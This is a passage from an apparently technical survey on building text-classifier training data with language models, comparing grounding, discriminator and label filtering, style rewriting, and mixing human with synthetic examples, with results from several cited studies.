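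The taxonomy of sarcasm made the generated tweets look more human but lowered macro-F1 from 0.55 to 0.51. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest the score fell because the taxonomy gave every kind of sarcasm equal weight, whereas a few kinds account for most real sarcasm. The kinds of sarcasm define the label, so getting their proportions wrong can change what the classifier learns to label as sarcastic. Varying the locations in generated news articles carries less of this risk, because an article's location seldom decides its topic.

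Han and colleagues developed a more elaborate form of grounding, which picks two real texts that are far apart in meaning and has the generator combine features of both, such as one text's sentence structure and the other's subject, while changing some features at random. When Phi-4 generated the data, classifiers trained on it beat those trained on data from simple and attribute prompts on five of six tasks. When Llama 3.1 70B generated the news data, this method produced a smaller vocabulary than simple prompts did (about 24,000 words compared with 33,000), but the resulting classifier had a slightly higher F1 (84.0 compared with 82.3).

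### Filtering for human style or for correct labels

The filtered sarcasm data looked the most human of the synthetic sets but produced by far the worst classifier. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that the score of 0.56 overstates how human the data looks, because the filter and the measurement used the same criteria. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.27. Since 77 percent of the test tweets were sincere, it must have labeled at least 65 percent of the sincere ones sarcastic. One possible cause is class imbalance, if the filter removed far more sincere tweets than sarcastic ones. The filter probably also left little data, because a discriminator had classified only 13 to 15 percent of the grounded tweets as human.

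In theory, a developer can use a discriminator to correct a synthetic corpus. If the discriminator accurately estimates a text's probability D of being human, the text is D/(1 − D) times as common in human writing as in the corpus. Keeping texts in proportion to that ratio would reproduce the human distribution. Filtering cannot add missing kinds of text, so this works only if the generator produced every kind of human text at least occasionally. A text with D = 0.2 should be kept a quarter as often as one with D = 0.5, whereas a filter with a cut-off at 0.5 would remove every text with D = 0.2. The developer would also need to apply the method within each label to keep the classes balanced.

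A filter for wrong labels checks whether a text fits its label, not whether it looks human. The one in Abbasiantaeb and colleagues' study used GPT-4.1 and removed 9 percent of the turns in the main company dataset and 7 percent in the public one. In the smaller experiments without attributes, it slightly improved both classifiers on both datasets. On human messages from the company, the filter had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.84, so it probably also discarded some good examples.

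Label filters can also fail. Chung and colleagues removed texts that fitted none of the labels and found no consistent gain. They suggest that the filter may have deleted useful examples near the boundary between classes. Correcting a label avoids this loss because the text stays in the training set. Castillo-López and colleagues instead had the generator rewrite messages that seemed to fit the wrong intent, up to three times each.

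A classifier's behaviour during training can provide a rough check on labels without human annotation. On emotion classification, Lago and colleagues kept the third of each synthetic set that a classifier labelled correctly most often during training. The score rose for three of four generators, in one case from 40.8 to 49.0. Favouring hard examples instead is riskier because it can also favour labelling errors, as *Less is More* (2025), a paper on selecting synthetic examples, points out.

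### Rewriting in a human style

Another remedy is to keep the generated messages and change only their style. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues' rewriting models made synthetic messages look more human, which helped on public dialogues but not on the company's. Much of the difference arose because rewriting changed the meaning of more of the company messages. In a separate check, the filtering model found the intended intent in 97.8 percent of machine-written company messages before rewriting and 90.4 percent afterwards. On the public data, the share fell only from 94.7 to 93.8 percent.

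Removing messages with the wrong intent nearly eliminated the harm. The table shows how much macro-F1 changed with the version of rewriting that imitates other messages by the same user.

| Classifier and dataset | Without label filter | With label filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, company | −0.022 | +0.002 |
| DistilRoBERTa, company | −0.044 | −0.007 |
| Llama, public | +0.039 | +0.022 |
| DistilRoBERTa, public | +0.013 | +0.021 |

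Rewriting did not clearly help on the company data, even with the filter. The real users' writing was more varied there, and requesting a style during generation worked better. Style attributes alone, without filtering, gave Llama a macro-F1 of 0.763, compared with 0.727 after rewriting and filtering.

Pagan and colleagues' less detectable replies also drifted from the original meaning, so a developer who rewrites a synthetic corpus should recheck the labels.

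### Adding human text

The most direct way to restore human variety is to include human messages. When Yu and colleagues added each synthetic set to the full human training set, data from attribute prompts raised accuracy on all four datasets, by 1.7 to 9.3 points over human data alone. Data from simple prompts slightly lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews. Extra examples of rare classes probably contributed to the largest gain, which was on Stack Exchange questions, where the most common class in the human data had 1,284 times as many examples as the rarest.

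Mixing can backfire if the share of human text differs between classes, as it did when only two of the travel intents had synthetic examples. Every class therefore needs some human text, but even that may not be enough. Suppose humans wrote 900 of a common intent's 1,000 examples (90 percent) but only 10 of a rare intent's 100 (10 percent), and the rest are synthetic. If the classifier can recognise human style, it will count that style as 9-to-1 evidence against the rare intent in every real customer's message.

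The developer can remove this signal by weighting the examples so that human text makes up the same share of every class. Counting each of the rare intent's 10 human messages and each of the common intent's 100 synthetic messages nine times would make both intents half human by weight. However, the classifier may memorise the 10 messages. Collecting a few dozen more real examples of the rare intent would be safer, if possible.

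Pooling real and synthetic texts can also bias studies that measure something about human text instead of training a classifier. An example is a study of how strongly hedging predicts whether readers find a request polite. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that pairs each synthetic text with the real text it was generated from. The method bases the estimate on the human-labelled texts and uses the pairs to learn how closely errors in the synthetic data track errors in the real data. The synthetic texts make the estimate more precise if the errors are related, and have no influence, once the sample is large enough, if they are not. Fine-tuning a classifier on a pooled corpus has no such safeguard, so the developer still has to compare the result with a classifier trained on the human messages alone.
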